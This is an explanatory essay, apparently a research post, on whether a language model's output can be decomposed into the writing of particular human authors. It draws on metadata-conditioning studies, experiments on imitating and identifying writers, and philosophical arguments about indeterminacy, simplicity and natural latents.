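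This doesn't establish that the group had a similar effect on any commercial model. Its edits made up half of a tiny fine-tuning set, but they would be a minute fraction of a real corpus. Gnauck also belongs to the group. The random passages weren't about animal welfare, so the result may show only that text about a subject influences answers about it, whoever wrote the text. A better test would compare the group's edits with other people's passages on animal welfare.

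None of these experiments ranked individual authors. Adding up document scores wouldn't be enough, as the estimates for Ann's posts showed.

### What author labels change

If every training document began with its author's name, the name would be part of the text that the model learns to predict. The distribution would then give the probability $p(s,x)$ of each name $s$ together with each text $x$, and this fixes both the weights and the components:

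$$w_s=\sum_x p(s,x),\qquad p_s(x)=\frac{p(s,x)}{w_s}$$

The formulas need no assumption about how anyone writes. But $p_s$ is the distribution of text under a name, which may differ from the distribution of text that person wrote. Documents headed "Ernest Hemingway" could include novels, parodies, misattributed quotations and interviews in which someone else asks the questions. Text that Hemingway published without a byline would belong to another component.

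*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit to explain the effect on predictions. Without source labels, a few Reddit-style sentences can put a model into "Reddit mode". If the model receives the source as a separate input, its prediction no longer depends on the inferred weights.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left the domain out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data.

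| Label in front of each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Web domain | 56.7% |
| Random string standing for the domain | 56.7% |
| Topic assigned by another model | 56.6% |
| Web domain, with no unlabelled training at the end | 50.3% |

Random strings worked as well as real domains, so the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together, not from the names. Topics worked about as well, so dividing the corpus by source has no special advantage. A model trained only on labelled text did much worse when the tests omitted the label (last row). A model may learn how each labelled source writes without learning to combine the sources well when it receives no label.

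Gao and colleagues also trained the model to predict only the documents, not the labels in front of them. The model therefore learned what text to expect from a given domain but not how common the domain was. This kind of training makes the mixture's components observable but leaves their weights unspecified.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put labels for type, language, domain and source in front of every training example. They first trained it to predict both the labels and the text, and later only the text. The first stage could teach a model how often each source appears in its training data, but a source such as a website may have thousands of authors.

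Labels can also change how well a model infers an unnamed source. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring hidden properties of the source from short prompts. With longer prompts, these models did as well as models trained without labels.

A label can affect a model's output without referring to anything real. Gao and colleagues made up web addresses such as factquizmaster.com to suit the tests, and these slightly improved the scores of the model trained with labels. A model will give some distribution of text for any name we supply, so a response to "write as Jane Smith" is no evidence that the training data included her writing.

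### Imitating individual writers

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) compared six models released by January 2026. From 3,227 Amazon reviewers, they chose 100 whose reviews were especially consistent in style. In each prompt, they gave the model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked it for a new review in the same style about a different type of product.

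The researchers measured success with a network that converts a text into a vector representing its style. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. On reviews written by people, a distance threshold of 0.265 best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors.

| Text compared with an author's reviews | Average distance | Under the threshold |
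|---|---|---|
| Review by the same person | 0.20 | |
| Review by a different person | 0.37 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro's imitation | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's imitation | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2's imitation | 0.45 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro's imitation | 0.46 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2's imitation | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast's imitation | 0.49 | 1.5% |

Most imitations were further from the target than a typical stranger's review. Gemini did best, largely by copying. Under each type of prompt, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, compared with 58 repetitions between the two halves of the authors' own reviews. More consistent writers were generally easier to imitate. The rank correlation between a writer's inconsistency and the imitation's distance from the target was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and 0.37 to 0.45 for the GPT models and Grok, but it wasn't statistically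 significant for DeepSeek. An unusual style made no reliable difference for any model.

These models are nearly a year old, and their prompts included the samples. The experiment therefore measures how well they copied a style from the prompt, not what they had learned about anyone in training. Desai and colleagues tested that learning more directly by giving the newer Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum. For each of 565 users, the model wrote two comments in the user's style, then tried to identify the user from each comment.

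Opus 5.5 had rated 166 of these users as familiar and identified them from their real comments. It identified 45% of them from at least one of its own imitations. It did so for none of the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor identified from real comments. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a crude caricature, such as a complaint about compilers for a user known for making them, might have been enough to identify someone.

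### Identifying individual writers

Current models are much better at identifying writers than the earlier models were at imitating them. In late 2026, Desai and colleagues asked models to name the writer of a single text, without internet access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The reviews had never been public, so the models can't have memorised who wrote them.

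Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for comments by users with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year, and 2% for comments by users with none. It gave the same answer in all five runs for only a third of the comments, though most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

A short sample can be enough to identify a familiar writer. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of unpublished text, while ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

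Subject matter accounts for some of this success. For each of 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given only five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. The full text helps, but it contains more of the argument as well as more of the style.

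### Why these abilities don't fix the weights

Identifying a text's author and imitating a writer from a username alone both require information about particular writers, so these results show that large models contain a good deal of it. They don't show how much weight each writer has when the model produces text unprompted. When a model identifies the author of a distinctive text, the evidence in the text can outweigh large differences in the writers' prior weights.

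Suppose a review is a million times as likely under Ann's distribution as under everyone else's combined. A model that gives Ann a prior weight of 1/100 will assign a 99.99% probability to her having written it, and a model that gives her 1/10,000 will assign 99%. Both attribute the review to Ann, though without a prompt the first will write like her a hundred times as often. Her prior weight matters even less if we ask for an imitation of Ann by name, because the request already identifies her.

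A model's information about a writer may also come from other people's writing. A model could identify a scientist from news reports about their research, or imitate a novelist from reviews that quote the best-known passages. Deleting everything the scientist or novelist wrote from the training data might then have little effect on either ability.

An investigator could instead collect unprompted text from a base model, have another model name the likeliest author of each piece, and count the names. Sorting the pieces by the writer's likely profession or birth month would also produce weights, so getting weights for authors wouldn't show that the model had learned a mixture of authors. The count would also favour well-known people. Desai and colleagues instructed their models to give a name even when uncertain, and the models almost never identified writers they had not learned about, so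 text that resembles an obscure writer's would usually be credited to someone else.

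## Whether there is a fact about which humans are imitated

An investigator who had every prediction a language model makes, every parameter of its network, the complete training corpus and a reliable record of who wrote each document could answer some questions about which humans the model imitates. Other questions might remain open, with no further facts to discover that could settle them.

Suppose that two incompatible accounts fit all possible evidence equally well. Philosophers call the choice between them merely underdetermined by the evidence if some fact still makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if there is no such fact. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* sets out these definitions, which come from W. V. O. Quine's work. For Quine, a choice is indeterminate if it stays open even after we fix all the physical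 facts, including those nobody can observe.

We can't tell from the model's predictions whether two fans or one undecided person wrote the football posts, but there is a fact about who typed them, so the choice is only underdetermined. We can ask whether there is also such a fact for each meaning of "Which humans does a language model imitate?"

| Question | Do the model's predictions settle it? | Would all the facts settle it? |
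|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the training text? | No | Yes |
| Which components make up the learned distribution? | Only if we restrict what counts as a component | Only with the same restriction |
| Does the network represent a particular source? | No | Yes, once we decide what counts as representing |

### Quine's argument about translation

A sensible question could have no answer even when all the facts are known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes in detail Quine's best-known example, a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then checks the guess by pointing at rabbits and owls and asking "Gavagai?" But "undetached part of a rabbit" would also pass every such check, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also its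 parts.

The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would favour the whole rabbit only if the linguist has correctly translated the phrase for "is the same as". The phrase might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a "yes" would fit the parts just as well.

Another of Quine's examples is closer to a mixture. A Japanese phrase for "five oxen" contains a word for "five", a classifier used for animals, and a third word. On one account, the classifier belongs to the numeral and the third word means "ox". On the other, the third word means "cattle", and the classifier works like "head" in "five head of cattle". Both accounts give the whole phrase the same meaning but divide that meaning differently among the words. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as saying that "there is no question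 of right and wrong" between the two accounts.

The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the standard reply. Evidence also underdetermines physics, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about electrons, so he saw no reason to treat meaning differently. Quine answered that translation stays open even after we have settled on a complete theory of nature. McGinn sides with Chomsky in *Determinacy of Translation*, arguing that Quine treats a mere logical possibility as serious science, and that people are no more likely to mean rabbit parts by "rabbit" than newly observed electrons are to have a positive charge.

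Chomsky and McGinn may well be right about translation, but their reply doesn't help with components. It assumes that the speaker means something and that behaviour is evidence of that meaning. A document distribution is only a list of probabilities, and a decomposition is a way of writing them as a sum. The number 10 can be written as 7 + 3 or as 6 + 4, and neither is the one correct decomposition. If a bag holds seven apples from one tree and three from another, that split is a fact about the bag's history rather than about the number 10.

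The indeterminacy also has limits. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction* points out that Quine denies only that there is a fact about which whole account to choose. Once we choose the alternator and the coin as the components, the alternator's weight after 0101 is 8/9, and any other number is wrong.

### Choosing the most useful authors

Quine accepted that people translate successfully. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a translator has good practical reasons to choose "rabbit", since it makes conversation with the speaker easier. We could also choose a decomposition for practical reasons.

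Nardo considered this pragmatic solution when setting out the problem for language models. On this view, the right decomposition is the one that works best for consulting experts. For example, suppose we have three experts, one on fair coins, one on coins that always land heads and one on coins that always land tails. If we split the model's distribution into those three coins, we can ask each expert for a prediction and average the answers.

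Nardo's other example is a model writing a dialogue in which Julius Caesar and Cicero discuss their mothers. The pragmatist would say that the model is simulating Caesar and Cicero if historians of the late Roman Republic are the people best able to predict, explain or control its output. On this view, the mixture theory is advice about whom to consult. Nardo thinks the advice is sound but rejects it as an account of what the theory means, and hopes for a more objective one.

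We could test the advice with a forecasting contest. Historians, Latin teachers, novelists and people who work with language models would each assign probabilities to possible continuations of the dialogue, and we would score their forecasts against what the model wrote. If the historians won, that would support describing the dialogue in terms of Caesar and Cicero. They might easily lose, because a model's version of Caesar probably comes as much from plays, school essays and historical novels as from scholarship. If the novelists won, the useful components would be kinds of writer about Caesar rather than Caesar himself.

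A pragmatist can therefore answer the question about components for a given purpose and a given group of predictors. The answer can be a tie, as when sorting web pages by topic and sorting them by format helped Wettig and colleagues' models almost equally, and a pragmatist then has no reason to call either sorting the true one. The pragmatic view also can't establish who wrote the training text, since a historian could predict the dialogue well even if no historian had written any of the corpus.

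### Whether simplicity picks out the authors

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the rule fails for a closely related problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who watches a person's behaviour and wants to work out what the person values. Behaviour depends on both the person's values and how well the person pursues them. In their model, a reward function $R$ represents the values, a planner $p$ that turns rewards into actions represents the reasoning, and a policy $\pi$ represents the complete pattern of behaviour. The observer knows $\pi$ exactly and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

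Any reward function will fit with a suitable planner. Take a person who drinks three cups of coffee every morning:

- The person might value doing exactly this and be perfectly rational.
- The person might value the exact opposite and always choose the worst available action.
- The person might value nothing and follow a fixed routine.

A simplicity rule does not remove these silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the behaviour, and another short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations above. Each of them is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. By a similar argument, reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation hardly changes its complexity.

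They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the silly ones. A sensible explanation has to include the strength of each human bias, such as how far irrelevant digits of a social security number change the price people will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about what is rational. But these arguments show mainly that the sensible explanation is complex. The silly ones would be about as complex if the shortest way to compute the behaviour goes through the person's real values and biases.

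The proved part of the result carries over to authors. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program. Given any decomposition with weights $w$ and components $P$, a short program can add up the components to get the document distribution $p$, then present $p$ as the work of a single author with weight one. Therefore

$$K(1,p)\le K(w,P)+c$$

where $c$ is a small constant that doesn't depend on the decomposition. The same reasoning applies to the decomposition with one writer for every text. It may have $10^{30}$ writers, but a single line of code describes them all, so this measure of simplicity doesn't penalise their number. If we instead prefer the fewest authors, the winner is always the single author of everything.

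Simplicity doesn't separate a sensible set of authors from its blends either. In one simple blend, every author writes as before half the time and otherwise writes as someone drawn at random from the whole population. The weights and the total distribution stay the same, and describing the blend takes only a few more bits. For the alternator and the coin with equal weights, this produces exactly the "mostly alternator" and "mostly coin" authors from the earlier examples. A difference of a few bits can't establish which set is right, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

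Whether the true authors are more complex than the trivial ones depends on the case. For the alternator and the coin, describing the two sources is probably the shortest way to describe the distribution, so they are as simple as the single author. The fifty people behind Mixture 1 are more complex, because recording how the weight is divided within the two halves, to the nearest thousandth, typically takes about 270 bits that don't help describe the distribution. Applying Occam's razor would merge each half into one author and lose the distinction between real writers who write alike.

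Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The assumptions that make authors identifiable play the same role. We can use samples to test whether a mixture of independent writers fits a model's text, but not whether "author" should mean an independent writer.

### Decompositions that earn their place

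A structural realist holds that some decompositions are real because they help explain the model. *Real Patterns*, a 1991 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, defends a general view of this kind. Roughly, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. Nardo's three coins pass this test because a few numbers replace a table of $2^{100}$ probabilities, whereas a description that gives each sequence its own writer is no shorter than the table.

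But Dennett also accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, both useful and each with its own errors, with no further fact about which pattern was the real one. The description with an honest tosser and a cheat is about as compact as the one with three coins. So realism about patterns doesn't guarantee a single set of authors.

David Lewis's reply to indeterminacy is stronger. The word "grue" applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Until that date, nothing in people's behaviour shows whether they mean green or grue by "green". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis holds that "green" means green because green is the more natural property. The fussy coin is a little like grue because it is an ordinary coin with an arbitrary exception, so Lewis could say that the ordinary coin is the more natural component.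 This works less well for people, because individual writers, professions and genres all seem fairly natural, and Lewis takes it as a basic fact which properties are perfectly natural.

Nardo hoped to use quantum mechanics to find the preferred decomposition. Physicists can write a quantum state as a sum of other states in many ways, just as we can describe a walk as a distance north plus a distance east, or as a distance north-east plus a distance north-west. In the "many worlds" interpretation, one of these sums has to correspond to the familiar world of solid objects. The usual modern solution is that contact with the surroundings makes some states much more stable than others. Nardo proposed adapting such a solution to language models but left the details for later. The resulting structure should exist in a trained network but not in a random one, and this requirement would already exclude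 the trivial decompositions.

Nardo did name one property that the solution would use, which is that the weights don't drift on average as an ideal model writes. This can't select a decomposition by itself, because it holds for all of them. If $xy$ is the text $x$ followed by the token $y$, then

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{w_s\,p_s(xy)}{p(xy)}=\frac{w_s\,p_s(x)}{p(x)}$$

for any component that belongs to an exact decomposition. The alternator's weight, for instance, starts at 1/2. After the next token it is 2/3 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, an average of 1/2. The blended authors' weights also keep their averages.

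*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more precise test. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must fully explain the connection between the observations, making them independent once the variable is known. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, exactly when each observation alone is also enough to determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

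Anything that can be determined from each observation alone is information the two share. Bob's variable has to contain all the shared information, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use either observation as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each observation, which is the second condition.

We can apply the test to 21-token texts by the alternator and the coin. For each token after the first, we record whether it differs from the previous one, which gives twenty results. We treat the first ten results and the last ten as the two observations.

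| Authors | Are the halves independent once we know the author? | Does either half reveal the author? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternator, coin | Yes | Almost always |
| Mostly alternator, mostly coin | No | No |
| Alternator, fussy coin | Very nearly | Almost always |
| One writer for each text | Yes | No |
| One author of everything | No | Yes, trivially |

With the alternator and the coin, either half of a text leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.006 bits about the source, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The fussy coin also approximately passes, but this matters little because the two accounts can be set up so that they disagree only when an ordinary coin happens to alternate throughout, which occurs in about one text in two million. The blends and the trivial decompositions all fail. These results are the best evidence that some decompositions of a distribution are better than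 others for reasons that don't depend on anyone's purposes.

However, the test may identify something other than a person. In the football example, it would identify the team supported in a long text, regardless of how many people wrote the texts.

Wentworth and Lorell also point out that natural latents don't always exist. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, so knowing one majority leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. Their theorem implies that any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must determine the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the majority doesn't fully explain the connection, since knowing that one batch had 90% heads predicts the next batch better than knowing only that most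 flips were heads. If writers vary continuously, say from very formal to very casual, then "mostly formal" could likewise be a category that every good description contains, without there being two separate kinds of writer.

For a real language model, we could sample long texts, split them in half and search for a label that meets both conditions. Finding a label that matched apparent authorship and left the halves nearly independent would support the realist view. More likely, the two halves of an essay would also share a subject, an argument and a set of examples, and a label that accounted for all of this would describe the document more than its author. Like the pragmatic view, this test concerns the components of the learned distribution, but it doesn't require a human purpose to choose between them.

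### Letting the network decide

Another way to settle the matter is to look inside the network and count as real only the components its computation uses. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that discoveries about networks' internal workings, including features that humans have no label for, call for an account of the algorithms the networks run. If that account contained a separate part for each author, it would resolve whether the network represents particular humans.

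The two programs for predicting the alternator and the coin show what the evidence could look like. One program stores a weight for each source and a probability that the coin's next token differs. If we change this probability from 1/2 to 0.2 and run the program again, its prediction of another switch after 010 rises from 0.9 to 0.97, and its prediction of a switch after a repeated token falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The counting program uses the number 1/2 only after a repeat, so changing it doesn't affect predictions made before any repeat. A single edit that changes one source consistently, in every prediction that depends on it, is good evidence that the program contains that source as a part.

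In a language model, the equivalent would be an edit that changed one writer's opinions or habits wherever the model imitates that writer, and left similar writers alone. Steering isn't enough, because different vectors can have nearly the same effect. If every edit to one writer also changed everyone of the same profession, period or tone, that would count against the mechanistic view of authors. The networks that store independent factors separately suggest that researchers would find this. Such a result would settle the question by showing that the network represents attributes and no individuals.

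Nardo raises a more basic difficulty in *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*. The same string of bits in a phone can stand for a whole number, a word or a date, and nothing in the phone's physical state determines which. A number stored in a network could likewise stand for a count of alternations or the logarithm of the odds on the alternator. Editing the number can't show which interpretation is right, since both imply the same results. Mechanistic evidence can therefore rule out many descriptions of a network, but some of the remaining ones may differ only in wording.

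The answer also belongs to one network at a time, so it can't show which components the distribution really has.

### When two descriptions convert into each other

Nardo's own response to the difficulty is that it is meaningless to ask which of two tasks a machine is really doing if each task reduces to the other. One task reduces to another if any machine that does the second can help us do the first with little extra effort. On this view, a phone running Google Maps finds routes, even though it only lights up pixels, because we can use it to find the way to the pub.

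By this criterion, asking whether the counting program "really" tracks the alternator is empty. After $k$ alternations without a repeat, the alternator's weight is $2^k/(2^k+1)$, so converting the count into the weight or back takes almost no effort.

Commenters on Nardo's essay objected that tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly, and that when the match is only partial, one description may predict better in new cases. One gave the example of Godot, software for making video games that uses shortcuts to reproduce the usual look of light. Someone who thinks of it as a simulator of light will make wrong predictions about a scene full of mirrors and glass. Nardo replied that every such description assumes normal conditions. For example, saying that a desktop computer multiplies matrices assumes that it isn't in the sun's corona.

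While we only sample text from a fixed model, the rival decompositions of the alternator and the coin are interchangeable. If we train the model on 0101 and assume that only the mixture weights change, they predict different results. Whether the question about authors is empty therefore depends on whether further training counts as normal conditions, and for language models it usually does. It would count against the deflationary view if one decomposition correctly predicted how training changed a model across many sets of examples, and in its favour if no decomposition predicted new cases better than the others.

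Converting predictions into a weight for the alternator takes little computation because we know exactly how the alternator writes. To calculate Ann's weight, we would need the probability that Ann would write each text, and nobody has that. A machine that supplied those probabilities would be doing most of the computation needed to find her weight, so predicting text and finding Ann's weight don't reduce to each other in Nardo's sense.

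The criterion doesn't apply to the question of who wrote the training text. One commenter asked about the difference between copying a poem by Rilke and writing one. The resulting pages could be identical, but a teacher who finds that a pupil copied the poem has learned a fact about the past. Nardo agreed that the tasks differ, since a photocopier can't write poetry.

The choice between two exactly equivalent descriptions can still matter once people act on one of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around just as Einstein's equations require. We could use either theory to make predictions, but the choice matters when the theories are about preferences. Suppose that under one theory a person wants coffee, and under another the person drinks it only out of weakness. Both may predict the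 same behaviour, but an AI system that acted on the first would make more coffee, while one that acted on the second would help the person cut down.

The weights on authors would matter in the same way if a company used them to divide royalties. With equal weights for the alternator and the ordinary coin, the alternator's owner would receive 50%. If the fussy coin replaced the ordinary coin and texts were four tokens long, the owner would receive 56%, even though the model's predictions would all be the same. The owners could reasonably ask the company to base payments on something else, such as who wrote the training text or how much removing it would change the model.
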